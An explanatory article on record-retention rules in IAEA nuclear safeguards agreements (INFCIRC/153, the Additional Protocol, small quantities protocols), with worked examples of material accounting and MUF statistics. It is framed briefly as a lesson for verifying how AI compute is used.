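# Record retention rules in nuclear safeguards agreements, and what they suggest for verifying AI compute

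## How nuclear material is accounted for

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept these checks in a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Much of the work is bookkeeping. A plant records what material it holds, the state declares the totals, and inspectors compare the declaration with the books and with the material itself. The inspected party must therefore keep its books long enough for inspectors to expose a false declaration.

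Verifying how others use AI computing power raises the same question, because a company or government could misstate what its AI chips had been doing without anyone suspecting it for years. Inspectors could still count the chips by then, but a finished calculation leaves little behind except the records someone kept.

### Operator, state and IAEA

Comprehensive agreements follow the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Under these agreements, the operator of a plant measures the material, keeps the ledgers and periodically takes inventory. The state runs a national system of accounting and control, collects the operators' figures and reports them to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies the findings of the state's system, partly through its own measurements and observations. It must make full use of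 the state's system and avoid repeating the state's work unnecessarily, so inspectors normally start from the inspected party's figures.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear material accounting to bank auditing. A bank's own staff carry out internal audits, much as a state checks its operators. Outside auditors check, among other things, that the managers are not stealing money. The IAEA acts as the outside auditor, with the state as the management it checks.

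Nuclear material accounting uses records, which stay at the plant, and reports, which go to the IAEA through the state. Records include ledger entries, weighing slips, laboratory results and shipping documents. Records and reports are easy to confuse because operators prepare the reports from the records and many of the same numbers appear in both. The model national regulation annexed to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) covers records and accounting reports in separate articles. Retention rules, including the five-year minimum in comprehensive agreements, apply only to the records.

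A state must report a change in a plant's stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and the results of a stocktaking within 30 days of the stocktaking. The IAEA then has its own copy of the report. According to the IAEA handbook, the agency's information system keeps an audit trail of all changes to the accounting data, so there is a record whenever a state corrects an old declaration.

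But reports contain much less detail than the records behind them. For instance, states do not report movements within a single accounting area, and their reports give quantities without the calibrations and laboratory sheets used to calculate them. If a plant destroys its records once the retention period ends, the IAEA still has the declaration but may have lost the evidence that would contradict it. The handbook advises the state authority to archive records as well, which gives inspectors a second place to look, but the same state controls that archive.

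### The terms, in a small fuel store

Suppose a power station has a locked store for fresh fuel. The fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods with uranium sealed inside.

For accounting purposes, the store can be a *material balance area*, which is an area for which the operator can determine how much nuclear material enters and leaves and, when necessary, how much is inside. A whole plant is often one area, but large and complicated plants have several.

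The unit of account within the area is the *batch*, a portion of material whose quantity and composition are defined by a single set of specifications or measurements. Ten identical assemblies from one delivery might be one batch, or each might be its own batch. For enriched uranium, the ledger shows how many grams of uranium each batch contains and how many of those are uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for reactors and bombs.

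Those grams come from *source data*, the original measurement and calibration data. Here they would include the weight of the uranium oxide in the rods, the factor for converting that into a weight of uranium, and the proportion of uranium-235. The fuel factory, not the power station, made these measurements, and the store's books repeat its figures. This is common enough that the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists a reporting code for quantities that another area measured and the present one did not remeasure. The evidence behind a number in the store's ledger may therefore be held at a different plant, or in a different country with a different retention period.

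Suppose the store starts the year with 40 assemblies, receives 60 and sends 52 to the reactor. Its *book inventory*, the quantity found at the last stocktaking adjusted for all changes recorded since, is 48 assemblies. At the end of the year, the staff read the serial numbers in the store and list what they find, which gives the *physical inventory*, the quantity actually on hand. *Material unaccounted for*, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. If the staff find 48 assemblies, MUF is zero. If they find 47, MUF is the amount of uranium in one assembly, and somebody has to explain where that assembly went.

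### Counting and measuring

The fuel store is an easy case because everything in it is an item. The IAEA classes most reactors and fuel stores as item facilities. Inspectors there count the items, check their identities and confirm that nobody has opened them. MUF should be exactly zero, and any other value indicates a problem, though perhaps only a clerical mistake.

Accounting is less exact at bulk handling facilities, which handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. These include plants that convert or enrich uranium, make fuel, or reprocess used fuel to separate its plutonium and uranium. Unlike a banknote, a drum of uranium oxide has no value printed on it, so the operator can only estimate its contents by weighing it, taking a sample and analysing the sample, with some error at each step. Even an honest plant will therefore normally have a nonzero figure for material unaccounted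 for (MUF). A negative MUF means that the staff found more material than the books recorded. According to the IAEA handbook, a nonzero MUF does not by itself show that anyone diverted material, but it is an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion.

Some of the material is also out of reach, because powder settles in filters and solution leaves deposits inside pipes. The operator has to estimate this "hold-up" from models, which have larger uncertainties than ordinary measurements. Some of it may come out only when workers dismantle the plant. By then the estimates in the ledger could be many years old, and checking them would require the data used in the models.

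The number of fuel assemblies in a reactor stays the same through months of operation, but the uranium in them burns and plutonium forms. The operator calculates the amount of plutonium from data on how much power the reactor has produced, rather than weighing it. The reactor's power log is therefore part of the nuclear accounts, even though it doesn't record any quantity of plutonium.

A more basic weakness of counting containers is that it doesn't reveal whether any are empty. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory textbook (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a store of forty cans, each holding about 2 kg of plutonium. The state removes all the plutonium from four cans and about 0.1 kg from each of the other 36, roughly 11.6 kg in total, but leaves every can on the shelf. Inspectors who only counted the cans would find none missing.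 If they choose 18 cans at random and examine them with a method that would reveal an empty one, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. If they examine only one can, the chance is 10%. The smaller removals from the other 36 are harder to detect, because inspectors must distinguish 1.9 kg from the declared 2 kg.

In this example the state has left its books unchanged, so they list plutonium that is no longer there. It could instead adjust the books to match what remains. Every can would then agree with its declared value, and the missing plutonium would appear as MUF, which would be obvious in a store of cans but might pass as measurement error in a large bulk plant. A third method is to hide the loss in material that is hard to measure. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a state that removes good product and overstates the plutonium or uranium in its waste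 by the same amount, so that the books balance.

Old records seem most useful against the overstated waste, because that entry should be backed by a sample analysis and an instrument calibration, and a forger would have to make all three agree. They help less where the books are accurate and the loss appears as MUF. There would be no false entry to find, though inspectors could still use the source data to check whether the measurement errors were as large as the operator claimed.

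### How much, and how soon

INFCIRC/153 states that the objective of safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities ...". The IAEA had to define "timely" and "significant" numerically.

A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they exceed the smallest masses that could explode. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that the IAEA relied on a 1967 United Nations report and chose, as a matter of policy, the amount a state would need for its first weapon.

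Critics have long thought the numbers too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that a technically advanced state could build a weapon with 1 to 3 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has stated that 4 kg is hypothetically enough. The textbook accepts that a weapon can be made with less than one significant quantity. It defends the figure as a planning value that helps inspectors decide how many items to sample, and says that it does not allow the IAEA to overlook smaller losses.

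The time limits came from estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon components. In the 2001 edition of its glossary the IAEA set its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a sudden diversion, close to those estimates:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
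| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals largely determine how often inspectors visit. A three-month goal for spent fuel means about four visits a year to a reactor, where a one-year goal might need only one. The goals are also rough. Rosenthal and colleagues think the one-year goal for low enriched uranium would be much shorter if it were set today. They point out that it dates from a time when most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which operators could not quickly switch to making weapon-grade material. Centrifuges can be switched much faster.

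The goals also vary by state. The 2001 edition already allowed longer goals for a state if the IAEA had concluded that it had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition no longer lists the three fixed goals among the IAEA's safeguards concepts. It describes detection time as a parameter for planning inspections, within an approach that the IAEA designs for each state.

The longest of these goals is one year, while records must be kept for at least five. Routine inspections also rely on fairly recent records. An inspector takes the book inventory from the previous inspection and updates it using the plant's records since then. If the only aim were to catch a sudden diversion in time, a plant could probably discard most of its records after a year or two.

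One use of the older records is to explain a pattern that emerges slowly. The IAEA can add up a plant's reported material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods from its own copies of the reports, and may notice that the total keeps drifting in one direction. A badly calibrated scale or repeated small thefts could cause that drift. The reports alone cannot show which, but the calibration data from those years might.

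Old records also help inspectors check a state's first declaration. The state must send the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which its comprehensive agreement enters into force. The report gives the stock on a single date, so to judge whether it is complete, inspectors have to work out how much material the state had produced and used before then. The IAEA handbook therefore advises state authorities to keep as much information as possible on nuclear activities from before the agreement, including any surviving accounting and operating records. These records may come from plants that have since closed and from years when no agreement required the state to keep them.

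## What the agreements require facilities to keep, and for how long

The rules on records are in paragraphs 51 to 58 of INFCIRC/153. INFCIRC/153 is a template, so the rules bind a state only when it concludes an agreement that repeats them, as comprehensive agreements do with little change. They bind the state, not the company that runs the plant, so the state has to impose them on the company through a law or a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this for accounting records in *§ 75.22 Accounting records*, which repeats the template almost word for word.

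### Paragraphs 51 to 58

Paragraph 51 requires the state to arrange for records to be kept for each material balance area. A large plant with several areas therefore keeps a separate set of records for each, and a transfer between two areas appears in both sets.

Paragraph 52 requires the state to help inspectors examine the records, particularly if they are not in English, French, Russian or Spanish. It doesn't oblige anyone to translate them. Paragraph 53 requires only that "the records shall be retained for at least five years".

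Paragraph 54 requires everyone who holds nuclear material under safeguards to keep accounting records, but requires only facilities to keep operating records. Facilities include reactors, separate storage installations, plants that convert, enrich, fabricate or reprocess nuclear material, and any other location that customarily uses more than one *effective kilogram* of it. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so one effective kilogram is 25 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, or 625 kg at 4%. A university laboratory with a few kilograms of low enriched uranium must therefore keep accounting records, but paragraph 54 does not require it to keep the operating records that would support them.

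Paragraph 55 requires the measurements on which the records are based to meet the latest international standards or match them in quality. An old record reflects the standards of its time, so anyone who uses it later also needs to know how accurate the measurement was.

Paragraphs 56 and 57 specify what the accounting records must contain. The records must show every inventory change, so that an inspector can work out the book inventory for any date. They must also show every measurement result used to determine the physical inventory. For each batch, they must identify the material and give its quantity, composition and source data, with separate accounts for uranium, plutonium and thorium. For each inventory change, they must give the date and, where relevant, the areas the material came from and went to.

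The accounting records must also show all adjustments and corrections, as INFCIRC/153 defines them. An *adjustment* records either material unaccounted for (MUF) or a difference between what the shipper stated and what the receiver measured. A *correction* fixes a mistake or substitutes a better measurement, and it must identify the entry it applies to, so an operator who follows the rule cannot simply overwrite an old figure. But if the plant has since destroyed the original entry, an inspector can learn little from the correction.

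Paragraph 58 covers the operating records. They contain the plant data, such as a reactor's power log, used to establish changes in the quantity and composition of the material, along with calibrations, sample analyses and estimates of measurement error. They also describe how the staff took the physical inventory and what they did to find the cause and size of any accidental or unmeasured loss.

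The operating records may matter more than the ledger for questions about the distant past, because the IAEA already has most of the ledger's totals.

### One batch of powder

An invented example shows how many records a single batch can generate. A fuel factory receives ten drums of uranium dioxide powder, enriched to 4%, from a conversion plant in the same country. By the conversion plant's figures, the drums hold 400.0 kg of powder that is 87.6% uranium by weight, or 350.4 kg of uranium. The factory reweighs the drums, analyses a sample and gets 399.8 kg and 87.5%, or 349.825 kg of uranium. In this example, the factory starts empty, handles nothing else before its next stocktaking, and finds no material left at that point.

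| Event | Entry in the factory's ledger | Evidence behind the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The drums arrive | Receipt: 350,400 g of uranium, 14,016 g of it uranium-235 | The conversion plant's weights and analyses |
| The factory measures the powder | Shipper/receiver difference: 575 g of uranium, 23 g of it uranium-235 | Scale readings, scale calibration, laboratory sheets |
| Staff throw away contaminated filters | Measured discard: 600 g of uranium, 24 g of it uranium-235 | Measurement of the waste and calibration of the instrument |
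| The finished fuel leaves | Shipment: 348,900 g of uranium, 13,956 g of it uranium-235 | Pellet weights, analyses and loading lists |
| Staff take the inventory | MUF: 325 g of uranium, 13 g of it uranium-235 | Stocktaking procedure, lists of what staff found, error estimates |

The ledger starts from the conversion plant's figure, even though the factory has its own. This follows the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001), a model text for the detailed arrangements between the IAEA and a state. The receiving plant always reports a delivery using the shipper's data, then separately enters the difference between the shipper's figure and its own. The two plants' reports of the transfer should therefore match exactly, and any disagreement about the measurement is still recorded.

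The factory's report to the state, and the state's report to the IAEA, would record the arrival of the drums in one line, with the date, the two areas, a batch name of up to eight characters and the weights. A four-letter code, GQLB, describes the material as pure, unirradiated, ceramic-grade uranium dioxide powder in drums of 20 to 50 litres. The form has no column for the scale reading, the calibration or the 87.6%.

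The same model text requires each area to number its reports consecutively, without gaps or duplicates, so the IAEA can tell when one is missing. It has no comparable way to detect a missing laboratory sheet that should be kept at the facility until an inspector asks for it.

The 600 g of waste recorded in the filters is the entry the factory could overstate to hide a loss. To check that figure years later, an inspector would want the instrument reading, the calibration from the day of the measurement and, ideally, the waste itself.

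### What inspectors may examine

Paragraph 72 of INFCIRC/153 sets out the purposes of a routine inspection, and the first it lists is to check that the state's reports agree with the plant's records. Inspectors may also look into the possible causes of material unaccounted for (MUF) and of differences between shippers' and receivers' figures. Paragraph 74 gives them the right to examine the records, and paragraph 76 gives them access.

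During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to *strategic points*, the locations that the state and the IAEA have agreed on for key measurements and surveillance. But they may also see the records kept under paragraphs 51 to 58, which cover the whole material balance area, so they can read about material in parts of the plant they have no routine right to enter.

Inspectors also have limited time. Paragraph 80 allows at most one sixth of an inspector's working year for each reactor or sealed store, which is 50 days because the document defines a working year as 300 days. Inspectors have to do all their counting, sampling, sealing and reading in those days. They are unlikely to read five years of laboratory sheets without a particular reason, so most source data will probably reach the end of its retention period without anyone from the IAEA seeing it.

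Paragraph 74 mentions examining records but not copying them or taking them away. A state could agree to give inspectors copies. If it doesn't, the IAEA will have only the state's reports and the inspectors' notes once the plant clears its archive.

INFCIRC/153 requires plants to keep records for at least five years and sets no maximum age for the records inspectors may examine. The better reading is therefore that inspectors can examine an older record if the plant still has it. A state could object that the plant no longer keeps such a record "pursuant to" the agreement. The IAEA could then ask for a special inspection, which can include access to further information and locations. The state has to agree to that wider access, although the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees safeguards, can require action it judges essential and urgent.

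Under paragraph 69, the IAEA can also ask the state to clarify any report, however old. In the seventh year of an agreement, it could ask about a report from the first year. The state would have to answer, but the plant might have lawfully destroyed the records the state needed to answer well.

### From two years to five

The five-year minimum replaced a two-year one. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA applied safeguards to particular plants and materials rather than to all the nuclear material in a state. Those agreements were based on INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 of 1968, which NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. The document already distinguishes accounting records from operating records, and its paragraph 36 requires both to be kept for at least two years.

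The two-year retention period dates back at least to February 1960, when representatives of seven states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, wrote the draft rules in the IAEA's *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960). India objected to safeguards on natural uranium, and the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia objected to giving the IAEA a veto over changes in a plant's design. Those two states also wanted the record-keeping plan to take any form that suited both sides. The report contains no objection to the two-year period and no reason for it.

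The draft does show how often inspectors were expected to visit. Several representatives favoured a formula that would have meant about one inspection a year for a 2-megawatt research reactor with 90% enriched fuel, and about eight for a 30-megawatt test reactor. At those rates, two years of records would normally span at least two visits. This may be why two years seemed enough, though the report does not record this reason.

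In 1964 the Board ordered a general review of the safeguards system, and it provisionally approved the result, according to the resolution in the IAEA's *Revision of the Agency's Safeguards System*. The states kept the two-year retention period but gave the IAEA less control over how plants kept their records. INFCIRC/66 requires the IAEA and the state to agree on a record system, whereas the 1960 draft had required the IAEA to approve the state's system.

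The increase to five years came with the treaty. The Board set up a committee in April 1970 to work out what the new agreements should contain, and the committee produced INFCIRC/153. About 50 states took part, and the committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016).

It is unclear why the committee chose five years, since INFCIRC/153 gives no reason. If the delegates debated the number, the most likely place to find the debate is a detailed review of the negotiations that the United States completed in 1984 and kept classified until 1996. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the review followed Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and public statements by former inspectors that they could examine only what a state declared. It was meant to establish what the negotiators had intended,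 though retention periods were hardly the main concern.

The IAEA's own files are harder to reach. In 2015 a committee of historians and other advisers to the US State Department complained that the IAEA kept its archives on safeguards policy closed to researchers, even those from its earliest years (*State Department Advisors Urge More IAEA Transparency*, 2015).

One possible explanation is that the new agreements made the material balance of each area the formal result of verification and limited the smallest facilities to one routine inspection a year. If a plant takes inventory once a year, two years of records cover only one or two complete balances, while five years cover four or five, which would be enough to show whether an unexplained loss was a single event or part of a series. But this is a guess, and the committee may have picked a period familiar from commercial bookkeeping.

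### What paragraph 53 leaves open

Paragraph 53 does not specify when the five-year retention period starts. Suppose a plant calibrates a tank in 2010 and uses that calibration until 2022. If the five years start when the plant makes the record, it may discard the record in 2015, seven years before it stops using the calibration. If they start at the last use, the plant must keep the record until 2027. Paragraph 53 is also compatible with starting the five years at the end of the accounting period or on the day the material left the area.

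Paragraph 57 gives a partial answer by requiring the records of each physical inventory to show the source data for each batch. If a drum filled and measured in 2015 is still in the store in 2026, the records of the 2026 inventory must show the 2015 data behind its declared contents. On this reading, the facility must keep the source data for a batch as long as the material stays there, plus five years.

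The argument has two weaknesses. A plant might copy the numbers forward each year and throw away the original laboratory sheet, which would preserve the declared value but lose much of the evidence that could show it was false. The argument also doesn't cover material that has been shipped out, removed as waste or consumed in a reactor. Inspectors need the records most for this material, because they can no longer check them against the material itself.

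Paragraph 53 also does not specify the form of the records, so a plant may keep them on paper, on film or in a database, and it need not keep the originals. The plant does not have to protect records against later alteration or keep the software needed to open old files. Paragraph 52 may help with unreadable files, because it requires the state to facilitate the examination of records, and inspectors cannot examine a tape that no machine can read. But that duty was written with the language of the records in mind, and a state could dispute how far it extends.

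The duty to keep records belongs to the state, so it continues after a plant closes, even if the operator goes bankrupt or dissolves. The state must find someone to keep the records from the plant's last year for at least five more years. After that, paragraph 53 allows them to be destroyed, even if workers are still dismantling the plant and finding material in its pipes.

The five-year retention period does not pause for an investigation. Many legal systems require a company to preserve documents once it knows of a dispute about them, but INFCIRC/153 has no equivalent rule. If a state destroyed relevant records during an inquiry, after the five years had passed, it would look very suspicious, and the Board could take that into account. The state would not have breached paragraph 53, though it might have breached its general duty to cooperate with the IAEA.

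### Subsidiary Arrangements and small quantities protocols

The *Subsidiary Arrangements* are the natural place to fill the gaps. A state and the IAEA agree on these working rules under paragraphs 39 and 40 of INFCIRC/153, if possible within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. The rules have a general part for the whole state and attachments for individual plants. Paragraph 51 requires them to describe the records for each material balance area, so they can specify which documents "as appropriate" means in the paragraphs on records.

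The state and the IAEA can change the Subsidiary Arrangements without amending the agreement. They could use the arrangements to specify when the five years start, require readable electronic copies, or provide for the closure of a plant. Since five years is a minimum, they could also agree on a longer period. The IAEA cannot impose a longer period on its own, because the arrangements need the state's consent and are meant to specify how the agreement's procedures apply.

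Outsiders usually cannot tell what a state has agreed to. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), which concerned the United Kingdom, was marked "for official use only" and became public later under European archive rules. Two states with identical published agreements could have different record-keeping duties in practice.

A state with very little nuclear material may conclude a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the detailed procedures in its comprehensive agreement. The standard text dates from 1971. The Board later approved a version that suspends fewer provisions and is not available to a state with an existing or planned nuclear facility (IAEA, *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols*, 2016).

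Both versions suspend the provisions on records, including the five-year minimum. Each lists the articles of the detailed part of the agreement that remain in force, and neither list includes the articles that correspond to paragraphs 51 to 58. The stricter version restores the provision that lets inspectors examine records, so they have a right to see records that the state has no specific duty to keep.

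The state still has to keep some records, because the protocol does not release it from running a national system of accounting and control. It also needs figures to know that it remains below the limits, such as one kilogram in total of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The practical risk is probably small while the state has so little material. But if it later builds a reactor and the full rules come into force, inspectors may want to know what it held during the years of suspension, when it was not required to keep records for any fixed period.

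### Records under the Additional Protocol

The accounting rules apply to declared material, and by 1991 Iraq had shown how much a state could do outside them. Laura Rockwood, the IAEA lawyer who drafted the Additional Protocol, told PNNL, a US national laboratory, that IAEA inspectors had been visiting a couple of reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha while Iraq carried out many other activities on the same site (*Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood*, 2006). She said the inspectors lacked the information and access to discover those activities.

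Rockwood recalled that the IAEA added a protocol because reopening INFCIRC/153 might have allowed states to weaken it. According to the IAEA, representatives of 61 states attended the drafting committee's first meetings in July 1996. The Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than its stocks of safeguarded material. Article 2 of the model text covers, among other things:

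- research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where it involves no nuclear material
- the buildings on the site of each nuclear facility
- the manufacture of specified equipment, such as centrifuge components
- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate their ore
- stocks of uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment
- certain waste on which safeguards have ended
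- exports of specified equipment and materials
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

The state makes its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and updates most of it by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. The state might therefore not report an event in January 2025 to the IAEA until May 2026, more than 16 months later.

Inspectors can check these declarations through *complementary access*, usually with 24 hours' notice. Rockwood explained that the drafters deliberately avoided the word "inspection", since they wanted a more technical and less political way to resolve questions. Article 6 lists what inspectors may do in each kind of place, and it includes the examination of records in some places but not in others:

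| Place | Records that Article 6 expressly lets inspectors examine |
|---|---|
| Anywhere on the site of a nuclear facility | None |
| Mines, ore concentration plants and locations with declared impure source material, exempted material or waste | Records of the quantities, origin and disposition of the material |
| Decommissioned facilities | None |
| Other declared locations for fuel-cycle research or equipment manufacture | Production and shipping records relevant to safeguards |

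Records of origin and disposition (what became of the material) let inspectors trace a consignment of uranium concentrate back to a mine and forward to a buyer. Production and shipping records could show, for example, that a workshop made more centrifuge parts than it delivered to its declared customers.

A plant counts as decommissioned once the equipment essential to its use is gone or no longer works, so that nobody can use the place to store or handle nuclear material. Article 5 lets inspectors visit to confirm this. They may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals and, after consulting the state, use other methods that the Board has approved. Their clearest right to read the old ledgers is still the one in the safeguards agreement, but the minimum period for keeping those ledgers may have ended years before the visit.

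The model text of the Additional Protocol sets no retention period for any record. It contains deadlines for declarations, notice periods for visits and rules for visas, but it does not require a mine, workshop or exporter to keep the records that Article 6 allows inspectors to examine. Like the safeguards agreement, it lets the IAEA ask a state to clarify its declarations, without limiting how far back the request may go.

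Whether the five-year rule in paragraph 53 fills this gap depends on Article 1 of the Protocol. That article applies the safeguards agreement's provisions to the Protocol where they are relevant and compatible. The IAEA could argue that a rule on keeping records is relevant to a right to examine them, and that nothing in the Protocol conflicts with it. Otherwise a state could make the right worthless by having its companies destroy all their records after each annual declaration.

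The wording of INFCIRC/153 counts against this argument. Paragraph 53 applies to "the records", which paragraph 54 defines as accounting records of material subject to safeguards and operating records of facilities that contain it. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts has no nuclear material and belongs to no material balance area. Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards under the agreement. Once a state obtains an exemption for a batch of uranium, the accounting rules no longer cover it. Article 1 of the Protocol can apply paragraph 53 to the Protocol, but the five-year rule would still cover only the records that paragraph 54 defines.

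The history of the Protocol also favours the narrower reading. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) examines whether the IAEA could have applied the new measures under its existing agreements. The negotiators largely avoided that argument and created explicit authority. The review concludes, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), that the Protocol's existence suggests the older agreements were not enough, "politically, if not also legally". If the IAEA needed a new agreement to see a workshop's shipping records, the older ones probably did not require the workshop to keep them.

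Some records fall under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. When a fuel factory ships uranium, its shipping record is an accounting record, so paragraph 53 applies to it even if inspectors also use it under the Protocol. Paragraph 53 also applies to waste records that date from before safeguards on the waste ended, at least until their five years run out. Neither document sets a minimum period for records that only the Protocol makes relevant. The state and the IAEA can agree on one in Subsidiary Arrangements for the Protocol, or the state can set one in its own law. Without either, inspectors may examine the records of a mine or a centrifuge workshop only for as long as its owner has chosen to keep them.

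## Reconciling old records with a material balance: the method and the Tokai plant

Inspectors can check a recent year's accounting records against the material itself, but for a year long past they depend more on the records and their source data.

### From the ledger to the tank

Suppose a reprocessing plant takes a physical inventory once a year, and the last one found 60 kg of plutonium. Over the next year the plant records 800 kg of receipts and 780 kg of removals, including waste. The staff then measure 76 kg on hand.

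The inspectors start with the ledger's arithmetic. The book inventory should be 60 + 800 − 780, or 80 kg. They add up the individual entries and check that each correction refers to an earlier entry. Many of the mistakes they find here are clerical. If a clerk types 4,250 g for a batch of 4,520 g, the total is wrong by 270 g. Swapping two digits always produces an error divisible by nine, so bookkeepers have long treated such an error as a hint that digits were swapped.

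Next the inspectors choose some entries and trace each to its source data. This plant measures its receipts in an input tank, after dissolving the fuel and before separating the plutonium. A gauge shows the height of the liquid, a calibration table converts the height into a volume, and the laboratory measures the concentration of plutonium in a sample. A batch of 4,000 litres at 2 g per litre contains 8 kg of plutonium, and 100 such batches make up the year's 800 kg. An inspector who has the gauge reading, the calibration table and the laboratory sheet can redo the calculation and should also get 8 kg.

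The inspectors then compare the records with the reports that the state has sent to the IAEA. They have to check in both directions, because an entry missing from the reports could point to a concealed shipment, and a reported item missing from the records might mean that someone changed the records after the report was sent.

A ledger can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the tank holds 3,980 litres whenever the calibration table gives 4,000. Each batch then contains 40 g less plutonium than the ledger shows, which adds up to 4 kg over 100 batches. The arithmetic is right, the entries agree with the laboratory sheets, and the reports agree with the entries. To find the error, an inspector would have to check the measurements the staff made when they calibrated the tank, or have them calibrate it again.

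After the books come the 76 kg that the plant claims to have on hand, which inspectors check by random sampling. If there are *N* containers and a diverter has emptied *d* of them, inspectors who want no more than a chance β of missing every empty one need to examine about

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

containers. If the 76 kg is in 38 cans of 2 kg each and four are empty, the formula gives a sample of 17 cans for a 10% chance of missing all four.

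To look for smaller removals, inspectors compare their own measurements with the operator's. Suppose they measure ten of the 38 cans carefully and find, on average, 50 g less plutonium than the operator declared. Across all 38 cans, that would be a difference of 1.9 kg. To judge whether the difference could be chance, inspectors compare it with its *standard deviation*, the typical size of a random error. About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and about 95% within two. If single comparisons have a standard deviation of 100 g, the standard deviation for all 38 cans is about 1.2 kg (38 × 100 g ÷ √10), so the 1.9 kg could easily be chance. If the difference is real, the store contains 74.1 kg instead of 76 kg, and the plant is missing more plutonium than its own figures show.

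An inspector cannot sample the store as it was ten years ago, but can calculate what it held by taking the present stock, adding everything the plant has removed since and subtracting everything it has received. This requires complete records for the whole ten years. Without them, the inspector has to rely on whatever earlier inspectors measured.

### When a difference becomes an alarm

The last step is to evaluate the difference between the books and the material:

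MUF = (beginning inventory + receipts − removals) − ending inventory
MUF = (60 + 800 − 780) − 76 = 4 kg

Suppose the plant measures its yearly receipts and removals with independent random errors of 0.3%. That is 2.4 kg on the receipts and 2.34 kg on the removals. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add:

σ = √(2.4² + 2.34²) = 3.35 kg

Here σ is the standard deviation of MUF. Including measurement errors on the two inventories would raise σ only to about 3.36 kg, because the inventories are much smaller than the yearly flow.

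Under a common rule, inspectors treat MUF as an alarm if it exceeds three standard deviations, which is about 10 kg for this plant. The 4 kg shortfall is 1.2 standard deviations, so it does not trigger an alarm. A plant that had lost nothing would show a shortfall at least this large in about 12% of years.

The threshold of three standard deviations is a compromise, because a lower one would detect more diversions but also cause more false alarms at honest plants. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's outside advisory group on safeguards listed the probability of a false alarm among four terms that needed numerical values. The group recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*).

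For the invented plant, a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 5.5 kg. Inspectors would then have about a 77% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in one year, compared with 27% at the stricter threshold. But an honest operator would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, compared with just over 1% at the stricter threshold. Kuperman and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms interrupt production and can lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, thinks the trade-off has shifted. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), he compared it with airport security, where the public accepted more false alarms after the attacks of September 2001.

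A loss must be at least 3.29 standard deviations for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate. That is 11 kg for the invented plant, but the threshold is much higher in a big plant. Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1%, the smallest loss inspectors could detect at those rates would be 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. They would have about a 6% chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity, barely above the false alarm rate.

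The 1% was the IAEA's figure for the expected error in a reprocessing plant's balance, and it was unchanged in 2001. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8% would leave the system far from able to detect 8 kg. The 0.3% errors in the invented plant are therefore optimistic.

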